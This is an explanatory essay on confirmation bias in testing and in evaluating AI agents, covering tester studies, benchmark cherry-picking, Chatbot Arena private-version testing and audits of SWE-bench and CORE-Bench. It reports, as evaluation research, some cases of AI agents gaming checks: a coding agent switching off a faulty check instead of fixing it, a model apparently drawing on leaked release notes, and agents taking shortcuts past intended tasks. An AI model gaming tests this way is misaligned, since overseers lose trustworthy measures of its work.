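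Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call this habit the *positive test strategy*, in which people test an idea on cases where they expect it to hold. They argue that it is often sensible. Positive tests were useless in Wason's task because his rule was much broader than most people's guesses. If the rule had been something narrower than the guess, such as "consecutive even numbers", only positive tests would have revealed the error.

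Their general argument compares two chances of being surprised. Let z⁺ be the chance that a case lacks some property although your rule says it has it, and z⁻ the chance that a case has the property although your rule says it doesn't. Let t be the share of all cases that really have the property. If your rule picks out about the right number of cases, then

z⁺ ≈ z⁻ × (1 − t)/t

Suppose a disease affects 10% of people, and a doctor's rule flags 10% of people but catches only half of those who are ill. Half of the people it flags are healthy, while only 5.6% of those it doesn't flag are ill. A doctor is therefore nine times as likely to discover a mistake in the rule by examining a flagged person as by examining an unflagged one. Klayman and Ha think most real questions are like this, because people usually try to explain uncommon things.

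A working program is different because it usually succeeds. Suppose the refund shop's staff sort 1,000 past requests into 800 they expect the agent to handle correctly and 200 they expect it to get wrong. The agent handles 720 of the 800 and 80 of the 200 correctly, so its overall success rate is 80%. The staff's predictions are wrong for 10% of the first group and 40% of the second. To find more of their wrong predictions, they should test more of the requests they expect the agent to get wrong.

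The two kinds of surprise don't matter equally, though. Klayman and Ha describe a personnel director who worries more about hiring someone incompetent than about missing someone good, and should therefore check the people judged competent. The shop is in a similar position. The failures it won't be prepared for after launch are the 80 among the requests everyone expected to go well, and only positive tests will reveal them.

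Positive tests can be a good way to look for mistakes and still give a bad estimate of how often the agent succeeds. If the shop tests only requests it expects to go well, the agent scores 90%. If those requests make up nine-tenths of the test cases, the agent scores 85% and passes. If they make up four-fifths, as in the actual traffic, it scores 80%.

### What testers do

Software researchers use "positive test" in a slightly different sense, to mean a test that gives the program the kind of input its specification describes. A negative test gives it some other input, such as letters in a phone number field. *Empirical Analysis of Factors Affecting Confirmation Bias Levels of Software Engineers* (Calikli and Bener, 2015) reports that Barbee Teasley and colleagues found testers were four times as likely to choose positive tests as negative ones, both in the laboratory and in more natural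 settings.

The right ratio in the refund example depends on what the test set is for. If customers send four ordinary requests for every odd one, the set gives a fair score, but it probably has too few odd requests to be good at finding faults. In an industrial experiment in 2013, Adnan Causevic and colleagues found that negative tests were more likely than positive ones to reveal defects, and that programmers wrote significantly fewer of them.

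In *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994) varied the testers' expertise, the completeness of the specification and whether the program contained errors. Testers favoured positive tests in every condition. Greater expertise and fuller specifications each seemed to reduce the tendency somewhat, and errors in the program sometimes increased it. In a second study, testers talked aloud as they worked, and their comments supported the view that the specification determines what testers think to check.

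The finding on specifications suggests that a team can help fix the problem by writing down more of what should happen in unusual situations. If the shop's policy doesn't cover a customer who paid half with a gift card, people working from the policy are unlikely to test that case. Real requests may be a better source of test ideas than the policy, which is one argument for sampling cases from the production log.

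The evidence on expertise is less consistent. The advanced testers in these early experiments were senior and graduate students in computer science, so the results are weak evidence about people with ten years in the job. Calikli and Bener read Teasley's studies as showing that experienced testers favoured positive tests as much as novices did, which conflicts with what Leventhal and colleagues report. In *Confirmation Bias in Software Development and Testing*, Calikli, Arslan and Bener (2010) tested 88 people, including employees at four companies and graduate students. Their bias was related to their skill in logical reasoning, but not to their experience or company size.

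Calikli and her colleagues measured bias with puzzles based on Wason's, not by looking at the tests people wrote, and compared the scores with defects in the software those people worked on. Developers with more biased scores tended to produce code with more defects, and modules tested by engineers with more biased scores had more defects found only after release. In a comparison of three project groups, the two with better scores also routinely used negative tests.

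These are correlations, and the puzzles measure reasoning skill as well as bias. A developer who reasons poorly may write more faulty code regardless of which tests they choose. The results for testers are somewhat stronger evidence, since testers don't put the faults into a module, but managers may give the hardest modules to particular testers. The studies make it plausible that a habit of choosing tests the program will pass lets faults through, but they don't show how many.

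The most detailed recent evidence comes from an experiment at the University of Oulu in Finland. In it, 43 first-year master's students designed tests for MusicFone, an app that recommends artists and plans trips to their concerts. The researchers dropped one student whose tests were all invalid, leaving 42. They counted a test as *consistent* if it checked behaviour that the specification described, including the rejection of a bad input, and as *inconsistent* if it checked something the specification didn't mention. For example, if a specification says only that a phone number field accepts digits, a test of whether it accepts the + sign in an international number is inconsistent.

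The researchers identified 18 possible consistent tests and 50 possible inconsistent ones. Each student's bias score was the share of the 18 that the student wrote, minus the share of the 50. Someone who wrote nine consistent tests and five inconsistent ones would score 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. All 42 students scored above zero. The course had taught them about inconsistent tests and encouraged them to write some in every lecture, so they presumably intended to. The study had no group of untaught students for comparison, so we can't tell whether the teaching helped.

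Lack of time is an innocent explanation for at least part of this result. The students wrote 371 valid tests between them, or about nine each. At that rate, a student who tested the specified behaviour before the unusual cases would have run out of time halfway through the specified behaviour. That order is reasonable, but it produces a high bias score. Lack of time doesn't explain the whole result, because six of the 21 students who had a full hour finished early.

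The other 21 students had only 30 minutes, with repeated reminders of the time. They felt the pressure but did not show more bias than the students with an hour. A real difference could easily go undetected in groups this small. *Confirmation bias and time pressure* (Salman, Turhan and colleagues, 2023) therefore combined the Oulu results with those of three replications. Across the four experiments, testers again favoured consistent tests, and time pressure significantly increased the tendency. Results differed between sites, for reasons the researchers could not identify. The combined result still deserves more weight than the Oulu experiment alone. It matters for approvals because teams often build their test sets shortly before a launch.

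### Separate testers, and AI that tests its own code

The software industry has two long-standing ways to avoid relying on programmers' own tests. In *acceptance testing*, before taking delivery, the customer checks that the program does what was agreed. In *independent verification*, a separate group checks the work, ideally with its own managers and budget so that the developers can't overrule it or cut its funding. The refund shop's approval test resembles an acceptance test, but the shop is both supplier and customer, so there is no separate customer with an interest in refusing delivery.

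A separate tester has less reason to want the program to pass and may not share the programmer's assumptions. But the experiments give only indirect support for the idea that separate testers find more faults. The Oulu students had not written MusicFone and had nothing to gain from its success, yet they still kept close to the specification. A separate tester who works from the same specification as the programmer is likely to miss many of the same situations.

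Professional testers describe similar pressures. For *What Leads to a Confirmatory or Disconfirmatory Behavior of Software Testers?*, Salman, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) interviewed twelve testers in a setting with dedicated testing teams. Time pressure pushed them towards tests that confirm the program works, while experience pushed them towards tests that might break it. The researchers suggest having colleagues review each set of tests and, if a team has enough people, dividing the testing among them, because different testers may spot different errors. These proposals are sensible, but twelve interviews in one setting can't show how many more faults a team would find by following them.

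Calikli and Bener's results also suggest that giving someone the job of tester is not enough to prevent bias. Researchers had significantly lower bias scores than people in the other roles studied, which included testers, developers and analysts. If that is right, a company might gain more from choosing testers who reason well, or from training them, than from moving the same people to another department.

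The problem also arises with AI coding agents, because one model can write a program and its tests in the same session. Suppose the shop's policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, but a coding agent takes this to mean 30 days from the order. It writes code that counts from the order date, then a test in which a customer who ordered 25 days ago gets a refund. The code passes this test, but it would wrongly refuse a customer who ordered 40 days ago and received the parcel 20 days ago. A test based on the same misreading would count that refusal as correct.

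One mistake about the policy is enough to make an agent write both the wrong code and a test that approves it, even if the agent has no motive to pass. Having a second copy of the model write the tests removes the influence of having seen the code, but that copy may misread the policy in the same way. A test written by someone in customer support, or taken from a real dispute about a late parcel, is more likely to expose the error because it comes from a different source.

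The same applies when the shop uses a language model to invent test conversations for its refund agent. If that model and the agent share a blind spot about gift cards, for example, the test will rarely require the agent to handle one. Meng's formula implies that generating more conversations would not help.

### How far this carries over to approvals

Many of the software experiments used students with little testing experience. In the Oulu group, more than 80% had less than six months of it. Professionals might do better, but the results on expertise conflict, so it is hard to say by how much. The auditors had worked in auditing for an average of five years and still leaned towards the company that had supposedly hired them, which is some evidence that this kind of bias is not confined to students.

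The subjects also had no product to launch. Real stakes could make the bias stronger, because a team that has spent a year on an agent cares far more about it passing than a student cares about a music app. They could also make people more careful, since a bad refund agent will cost the shop money and embarrass whoever approved it. Moore and colleagues argue in their 2006 paper that the effect depends on the audience. People tend to look for reasons to agree when they must justify themselves to someone whose preference they know, and think more critically when they can't guess that preference. An engineer reporting to a manager who has already announced the launch date knows what the manager wants.

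A larger problem is that writing a confirming test doesn't show that the tester wants the program to pass. A tester may start with the specified behaviour because it matters most to users, because the contract requires it, or because nothing else comes to mind. The Oulu students never ran the app, so their results don't even show whether it would have passed the tests they chose. To isolate the effect of wanting the program to pass, researchers would have to give all testers the same material and randomly assign who benefits from a favourable result, as Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman did with auditors.

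The remedy depends on why testers miss unusual cases. If they miss them because the specification omits them, a fuller specification or a sample of real requests should help, even if the builder still runs the test. If they miss them because they want the agent to pass, better material will help less, since people can read even complete evidence selectively. The builder would then need to have someone else make the judgement calls, or keep its own staff from knowing which answer favours the agent, as medical trials do when they hide from assessors which treatment a patient received.

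## How much can a builder gain by choosing the benchmark?

A *benchmark* is a ready-made test set that many builders use so that people can compare their products. A builder who can choose among benchmarks, or among the datasets that make one up, can often make a mediocre product rank first. Several studies have measured how much such choices could change a result, but their actual effect is harder to measure because builders rarely publish the results they left out. The best evidence comes from software for analysing biological data, where new methods do much better in the papers that introduce them than when other people test them. Almost none of this research is about AI agents, but the refund shop faces the same choices.

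### How far choice could move a result

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, tested 13 programs that forecast time series, which are sequences of measurements over time, such as the number of tourists each month. They ranked the programs on small selections from 13 public datasets and counted how many could be made to rank first by choosing which datasets to use.

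Papers that introduce a forecasting program typically use between three and six datasets. By choosing which three datasets to use, builders could make seven of the 13 programs (54%) come first and 92% reach the top three. With four datasets, those shares fell to 46% and 77%. With six, 77% could still reach the top three. Going from three datasets to six cut the risk of wrongly naming a program the best by about 40%, which would leave about four of the 13 able to come first.

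Choosing the benchmark helps most when a program's performance varies across tasks. TCN, a type of neural network, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, but it could rank first on a well-chosen set of six. ETS, an older statistical method, ranked near the top on almost every dataset, so it would gain less from such a choice. Similarly, the refund agent's score depends on the mix of cases only if it handles some kinds of request better than others.

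These percentages describe a builder who runs every dataset and reports only the most flattering few. They don't show that anyone has done this. On the other hand, Roque and colleagues varied only the datasets, whereas a real builder can often choose the accuracy measure too.

Even a method designed to be bad can look good on chosen data. Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *The UCR Time Series Archive*, which describes a public collection of time series that programs have to sort into classes. They invented a method that throws away the first quarter of every series and compares the rest in the standard way. They then wrote a mock report, using genuine numbers, in which this method made fewer errors than the standard one on all 20 datasets. On one of them, it cut the error rate from 14.8% to 8.0%.

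The archive held 85 datasets at the time. The method won on 19 of them and lost or drew on the other 66, counting only improvements of at least one percentage point as wins. One of the 20 wins in the mock report was smaller than that. The method's losses were generally larger than its wins. A random selection of 20 datasets would have contained four or five wins.

Dau and colleagues quote published papers that used 11, 22 or 48 of the archive's datasets without explaining the selection. They point out that a reader can't tell whether the datasets were cherry-picked, though they don't accuse anyone of it. They also praise a team that used 17 datasets and explained that its algorithm was slow and these datasets were small. For several years, the archive's maintainers gave access only to people who informally promised to test on every dataset, but some of those people still tested on only a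 few.

### How a few small choices get there

No honest researcher tries every possible selection and keeps the best. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, therefore asked how far someone could get by making one reasonable-looking choice at a time. They started from an existing comparison of 13 methods for predicting the survival of cancer patients, and reanalysed its results with different options for four decisions:

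- which of the 18 datasets to include (nine options, such as only those with many patients)
- which of two measures of accuracy to use
- how to score a method that crashed on part of a dataset (four options)
- how to combine the results from different datasets into one ranking (four options)

That makes 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 combinations. Eight of the 13 methods came first under at least one of them, and four more came second at best. The remaining method, which ignores everything known about the individual patient, came third at best. Ten of the 13 also came last or tied for last under at least one combination.

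The researchers then simulated someone with a favourite method. This person tries the four ways of scoring crashes, keeps the one that most helps the favourite, and then does the same for the ways of combining results, the measure of accuracy and the datasets, in that order. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best rank across all 288 combinations, and three more came within one place of it. All but two methods needed at most two changes from the original analysis.

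The refund shop has to make much the same four decisions: which requests to include, what counts as success, how to score a conversation that timed out, and whether to count each kind of request equally or in proportion to traffic. In the cancer study, the choice of datasets and accuracy measure affected the rankings most, and the treatment of crashes affected them least. If the same is true of agents, a shop that wants to limit its own freedom should settle the list of requests and the definition of success before it decides how to score timeouts.

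### How new methods do when other people test them

Researchers can find out what builders gain in practice by comparing a builder's own result with later results from people who have no stake in the product. Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues did this in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (2021) for programs that clean up the raw data from a chip used to study chemical marks on DNA. They looked for pairs of programs that were compared both in the paper introducing the newer program and in at least one later paper by people who had developed neither.

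They found 19 such pairs. In the introducing papers, the newer program won 18 of the 19 comparisons, or 94.7%. In the later papers, it won 64.3% of 77 comparisons, with draws counted as half. Because the later papers compare the same pairs, the drop can't be due to older programs being worse. The newer programs do seem to be better on average, since 64.3% is well above half, but by much less than the introducing papers suggest.

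If the figure from later papers is close to the truth, the odds rule used earlier for the shop's cleaning implies that the introducing papers favoured wins over losses by about ten to one. That ratio is very rough, because one more loss among the 19 would have halved it. Buchka and colleagues also repeated the analysis on the separate tests within each paper. The newer program won 83.2% of these in the introducing papers and 61.2% in later ones, so the introducing papers do report some defeats.

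The study has other weaknesses. The researchers did not search the literature systematically or record how large each win was, and the person who extracted the results knew which papers introduced a program and expected those to be optimistic. The gap also combines the effect of builders' choices with that of journals' preference for winners, since a program that loses its first comparison may never get a paper. Even if every team tested fairly, the published programs would include some that had been lucky, and these would do worse the next time.

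### Swapping two teams' tests

Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, tried to find out what causes such drops. For each of two jobs, they took two methods from different teams, four methods in all, and tested each method the way the other team had tested its own.

The researchers needed papers whose published code would run and reproduce the results. Most papers failed, and the researchers stopped looking once they had two for each job. They reran each paper's code and confirmed that the method did well on its own team's test. Then they swapped the tests, meaning the data, the rival methods and the scoring. They fixed each method's settings before looking at any results, to avoid favouring one. Finally, they swapped the parts one at a time to see which mattered.

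One job was to sort cancer patients into groups using several kinds of molecular data. A good grouping separates patients who survive for different lengths of time. The other job was to find, in simulated data, genes that are more active in one set of samples than in another.

| Method | On its own team's test | On the other team's test |
|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus (cancer groups) | Well ahead of all three rivals | Sixth of eight at separating patients by survival |
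| NEMO (cancer groups) | Best overall, by a smaller margin | Still ahead of all three rivals |
| SFMEB (active genes) | First in 13 of 15 settings | Behind every rival in 17 of 24 settings |
| MBCdeg (active genes) | Good in most settings, with some failures | Behind every rival in 10 of 15 settings |

Three of the four methods did worse on the other team's test, mainly because of the data. Changing the rival methods made little difference to SFMEB or MBCdeg. PINSPlus came first on survival with its own team's data, whichever rivals and scoring the researchers used, but was among the worst on survival with the other team's data.

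The result for PINSPlus is surprising because both teams took their data from the same public cancer archive and used the same three kinds of measurement. All ten cancer types that NEMO's team used were also among the 34 datasets PINSPlus's team used. PINSPlus found groups with significantly different survival in nine of those ten when it was run on its own team's versions of the data. The two versions differed mainly because the teams had prepared the data differently. For example, for liver cancer, PINSPlus's team kept about 369,000 measurements of one type per patient, while NEMO's team kept the 5,000 that varied most. For one type of lung cancer, the teams ended up with 110 and 341 patients.

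Two teams can therefore start from the same records, clean them in defensible ways, and get tests that favour different products. For the refund shop, this suggests that outsiders need to know both where the test cases came from ("last March's support queue") and what the staff did to them afterwards.

NEMO's steadier performance may be connected with where its test came from. Its team reused the design of their own earlier comparison study, which they had intended to be neutral, and added NEMO to the results. This gave them less opportunity to fit the test to the method. But NEMO is only one case, and it may simply be more robust.

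### Innocent explanations

Nießl and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop, and both probably account for part of it. They don't assume that any of the four teams picked its test to make its method look good.

The researchers ran PINSPlus on the new data with its standard settings. Its developers, who know the method best, might have seen that the data needed further preparation and gotten better results. If so, the original result was a fair measure of how the method performs when experts run it. Whether an agent should be tested that way depends on who will use it. A shop whose own engineers adjust its agent can reasonably do so, but a company that sells the agent to a hundred other shops should test how it performs when the customers' staff set it up.

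Teams also build methods for particular kinds of data and test them on those kinds. SFMEB's selling point is that it doesn't need normalisation, a step that puts samples on a common scale and can go wrong. Its team tested it on data where that step is error-prone, while MBCdeg's team did not. Testing a product on the work it was designed for is legitimate. An agent built for a kitchen appliance shop should be tested on complaints about kettles, and a poor score on airline bookings would be irrelevant.

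This second explanation fits SFMEB better than it fits PINSPlus, since the two cancer tests of PINSPlus used the same diseases and the same types of data. A builder who relies on this explanation also has to give up the general claim that the method is better than its rivals. The builder can claim only that it is better on data like the builder's own, and the users' data may be different.

### Choosing which version to publish

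Builders can also choose which version of the product to report, without changing the test. The best-known dispute over this involves Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. The site turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its contests, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

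*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some companies tested many unreleased versions of their models on the site under code names and published only the score of the version they released. The researchers collected about 5,900 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They identified 27 private versions from Meta, ten from Google, seven from Amazon and none from academic laboratories. Meta's 27 all appeared shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers, including the lead authors, worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and submits its own models to the site.

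Nobody outside Meta and the site's operators knows how the 27 versions scored, so the actual gain is unknown. Singh and colleagues estimated the possible gain by simulation, but their figures don't agree. Their summary of findings gives about 100 points from testing ten versions, and the main text gives about 50 from testing 20. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

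The estimates differ so much because they are based on different amounts of variation in scores between versions. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten versions will on average beat the typical version by 1.54 standard deviations. The gap is 1.87 standard deviations for 20 versions and 2.25 for 50. Dividing each estimated gain by the figure for its number of versions gives the standard deviation it implies.

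| Estimate | Versions tested | Gain in points | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary | 10 | about 100 | 65 |
| Singh and colleagues, main text | 20 | about 50 | 27 |
| LMArena | 50 | about 11 | 5 |

The operators' small figure is for identical models, whose scores differ only by luck in the votes. In their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, they argue that the larger figures mix this luck with real differences between versions, and that helping companies find their best version is part of a benchmark's job. The distinction is sound, and Roth drew the same one in experiments that separated lucky random seeds from models that really were better.

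Cohere's experiments on the live site give some idea of both effects. The researchers submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the operators. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so, as the operators pointed out, a 17-point gap is unremarkable. But a company that can publish the higher score still benefits from the gap. With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average.

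They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so part of the difference is probably real. Publishing the higher score instead of one picked at random would gain 19 points on average. This is much less than 100, but it comes from choosing between only two versions.

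A real difference on the site benefits users only if they get the version that earned the score and want what the site's visitors want. Llama 4 did not meet the first condition. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the site's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the version it entered was customised to appeal to human voters. They added the publicly available version to the site and promised to update their policies.

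Singh and colleagues provide some evidence on the other condition. They trained three copies of a model, with LMArena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mix. On 500 difficult questions drawn from the site, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of their contests against a fixed opponent. On MMLU, a general test of knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Training on LMArena data thus doubled the win rate on questions like the site's without improving general knowledge. LMArena objected that an AI model had judged the contests, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

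The researchers asked the operators to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company could test at once, suggesting three. In their reply, the operators adopted neither proposal but said they would state explicitly that every company may test several versions. They also planned to mark a company's score "provisional" if it had tested more than ten versions at the same time, until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records several changes to scoring methods between late April and October 2026, but none to the rules on private testing.

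New votes reduce the part of the gain that comes from luck. If the site pools old and new votes, a lucky 11-point lead after 3,000 votes falls to about 5.5 points after another 3,000. Scoring the released model on new votes alone would remove that part immediately. If the refund shop picks the best of several versions of its agent, it can likewise remove the luck by scoring that version on fresh cases.

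### Selection without anyone wishing for it

Builders may choose favorable benchmarks because they want their product to pass, but selection can also happen without that motive. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source "AI scientist" systems, which run experiments and write papers about them with little human help. It checked for four faults, including inappropriate choice of benchmarks and selection of results after the fact. It found several failures of varying severity, which were much easier to detect from the systems' logs and code than from the finished papers.

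If an automated system tests 20 variants and keeps the one with the highest score, the reported score will be too high for the same reason as the score of a company's best private version on Chatbot Arena. This kind of error can therefore occur even when no one is hoping for a high score.

Human wishes may still matter. People design these systems to find improvements, and the language models inside them have learned from research papers, in which new methods nearly always perform best. The preference for a good result may have moved from the researcher into the instructions and the training data. We also can't tell from tests of software how much of the gap that Buchka and colleagues found came from authors' hopes.

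They do suggest that a shop can't make its approval test impartial just by having an AI system assemble it. A system that is told to produce a test that "shows what the agent can do", and that can see the agent's results, is in much the same position as an engineer who wants the agent to pass. The shop would do better to have the system choose the cases before the agent attempts any of them, and to keep the log of everything the system tried.

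## Does it matter that failures are checked more closely than passes?

After a builder runs a test, people usually double-check the failures first. *One-sided review* means checking the cases the agent failed for faults in the test, but not the cases it passed. This can make the score less accurate even if every correction is right.

Suppose the refund agent attempts 1,000 cases and truly solves 800 of them. The grader wrongly fails 40 of those 800, perhaps because the agent wrote "$40" where the answer key has "$40.00". It also wrongly passes 40 of the other 200, perhaps because it checks that a refund went out but not which order it was for. The raw score is 760 + 40 = 800 passes, or 80%, which matches the true rate because the errors cancel out. Staff then read the 200 failures and correct the 40 mistakes, which raises the score to 84%. Deleting those 40 cases instead would raise it to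 83.3% (800 passes out of 960). If staff had corrected only the wrongful passes, the score would have fallen to 76%.

Reviewing only the failures can also make a score more accurate, if the grader was much too strict. The raw score is too high by the number of wrongful passes minus the number of wrongful failures. Correcting only the failures leaves it too high by all the wrongful passes, which is a smaller error only if wrongful failures outnumber wrongful passes by more than two to one. If the grader had wrongly failed 100 cases and wrongly passed 40, for example, the correction would have moved the score from 74% to 84%, closer to the true score of 80%.

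### How reviewers picked the SWE-bench cases

The best-documented example is SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark for coding agents with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the agent gets an *issue* (a bug report or a request for a change) and the code as it stood before anyone fixed it. The agent then writes a *patch*, a change to the code, without seeing the tests that will grade it. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Others check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The patch has to pass all of them.

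The human programmers who fixed the issue wrote the tests to check their own fix, so a different fix that works equally well can fail them.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the first large clean-up. The company drew 1,699 tasks at random and had 93 software developers review them, three to a task. It removed any task in which at least one reviewer found a serious fault, which eliminated 68.3% of them. OpenAI conceded that this was probably too strict. Of the remaining tasks, 500 became SWE-bench Verified.

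No agent's results influenced which tasks were reviewed, but the review form focused more on flaws that could make an agent fail unfairly than on flaws that could let one pass unfairly. Developers rated whether the issue was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. They could report tests that an agent could easily game in a free-text box for other major problems.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored 16% on the original set and 33.2% on the new one. OpenAI argued that the reviewers had removed impossible tasks rather than hard ones. It pointed out that scores rose even among tasks estimated to take a programmer a similar amount of time, and that it had kept as many of the longest tasks as it could. This is a good answer to the charge that the new set is simply easier, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining passes were genuine.

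In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) rechecked only the passing patches of three coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. They ran all of each project's tests, whereas the benchmark runs only the test files that the original programmers changed. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 points.

They also had a language model write new tests to find differences between each agent's patch and the human one. About 30% of the passing patches behaved differently. The researchers examined 77 of these by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. In one, a geometry program was rejecting valid points because its check for imaginary coordinates was faulty. The agent switched the check off in that situation instead of correcting it, so the program accepted invalid points too. Altogether, the researchers estimate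 that incorrect passes inflated the scores by a little over six points.

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the top score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found that 59.4% of these tasks had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name not given in the issue, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails.

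The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks audited. That is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. The audit did not cover the other 362.

The audit also found suspicious passes. A newer model, GPT-5.2, had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and for at least one of them its written reasoning used information from the project's later release notes. OpenAI concluded that models' training data had included some of the problems and solutions. It stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks are longer.

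A day later, a critic published *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* on the forum LessWrong. The critic had audited 100 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks with help from Claude, and named lenient tests as the most common problem. In one task, the agent had to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address.

OpenAI then carried out its own audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter looked at the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace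 Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to 8 July 2026, less than five months after the recommendation.

This time OpenAI set out to check that both successes and failures were genuine. Lenient tests were the main fault in 4.1% of all 731 tasks according to the agents, and in 9.4% according to the engineers. Both figures are probably too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and lenient tests produce few of those.

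| Review | How reviewers picked cases | What they mainly looked for | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 1,699 tasks at random | Vague issues and overly strict tests | 68.3% unfit to keep |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025 | Patches that had passed | Wrong patches | Scores about six points too high |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 tasks that o3 did not reliably solve | Reasons the task was unfair | 59.4% flawed, mostly through strict tests |
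| *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, February 2026 | 100 tasks at random | Lenient tests, and strict ones | Lenient tests most common |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | 286 tasks flagged by a filter | Faults in both directions | 200 or 249 broken |

### Tasks that no agent solves

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% and later 95%. In its guide, Anthropic presents the increase as a warning about faulty graders, one of which marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". Anthropic adds that the 95% score also came from a less constrained *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions.

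In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the benchmark's maintainers separated the effect of the scaffold from the effect of grading. Changing the scaffold raised the score from 42% to 78%. Correcting the grading then raised it to 95%, after the maintainers accepted eight answers that the grader had rejected and removed one task whose data was no longer online. The scaffold change therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the gain.

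Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, had reported the grading faults, and the maintainers spent three days checking them. Having the maintainers check is better than letting the builder regrade its own model, but the checks they describe concern answers the grader had rejected. They defend this approach by arguing that the "last mile" of unsolved tasks needs checking by hand because grading bugs are often the reason these tasks go unsolved. When they built the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20%, and few got far enough for odd details in the grading to matter.

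Capable agents also find shortcuts that nobody foresaw. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent that was told to reproduce a figure from a paper by running scripts but read text files instead. An answer produced this way can pass, and a review of unsolved tasks would then miss it.

Anthropic's rule of thumb is that if a leading model never passes a task in many attempts, say 100, the task is probably broken. That is a sensible reason to recheck the task but a risky reason to drop it, because 100 failures show only that success is rare. An agent with a 3% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 100 about 5% of the time. If the refund agent never correctly handles a customer who paid half with a gift card, the test case may be faulty, or the agent may have a real flaw that the shop needs to know about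 before launch.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) advises builders to look for suspicious passes as well as suspicious failures. If agents keep failing easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on difficult ones, there may be a shortcut. The researchers applied this advice to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites. Agents succeeded at one type of attack so consistently that the researchers suspected a bug. They found that agents could reach the target server directly, and closing that route lowered success rates by 10%.

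Developers have also left out some SWE-bench Verified tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, though Anthropic used all 500 for later models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests, uses 484. It excludes 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its computers, for instance because their tests need internet access.

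If a model passed 375 of 500 tasks and its builder dropped 23 of the failures, its score would rise from 75% to 78.6%. But there is no sign that anything like this happened. Epoch AI calculated that leaving out its 16 tasks would change one model's score from 59.9% to 59.8%, and at least one test run had solved 11 of the 16.

### Why start with the failures?

The main defence of these reviews is that the faults were real. A programmer who fixes a bug correctly shouldn't fail for choosing the wrong function name. Outside evidence also supports OpenAI's findings. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI system that inspects benchmark tasks for faults. The system flagged both tasks that OpenAI had published as examples of unreliable grading, without being given OpenAI's account.

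Reviewers also have limited time. Having six engineers read each of 138 tasks took 828 reviews, and covering all 500 would have taken 3,000. In the refund example, one in five failures is a grading mistake (40 of 200) but only one in twenty passes is (40 of 800), so a reviewer who starts with the failures finds mistakes four times as fast. A failed test also comes with an error message that shows where to look, whereas Wang, Pradel and Liu had to develop a new technique to find the wrong patches among the passes.

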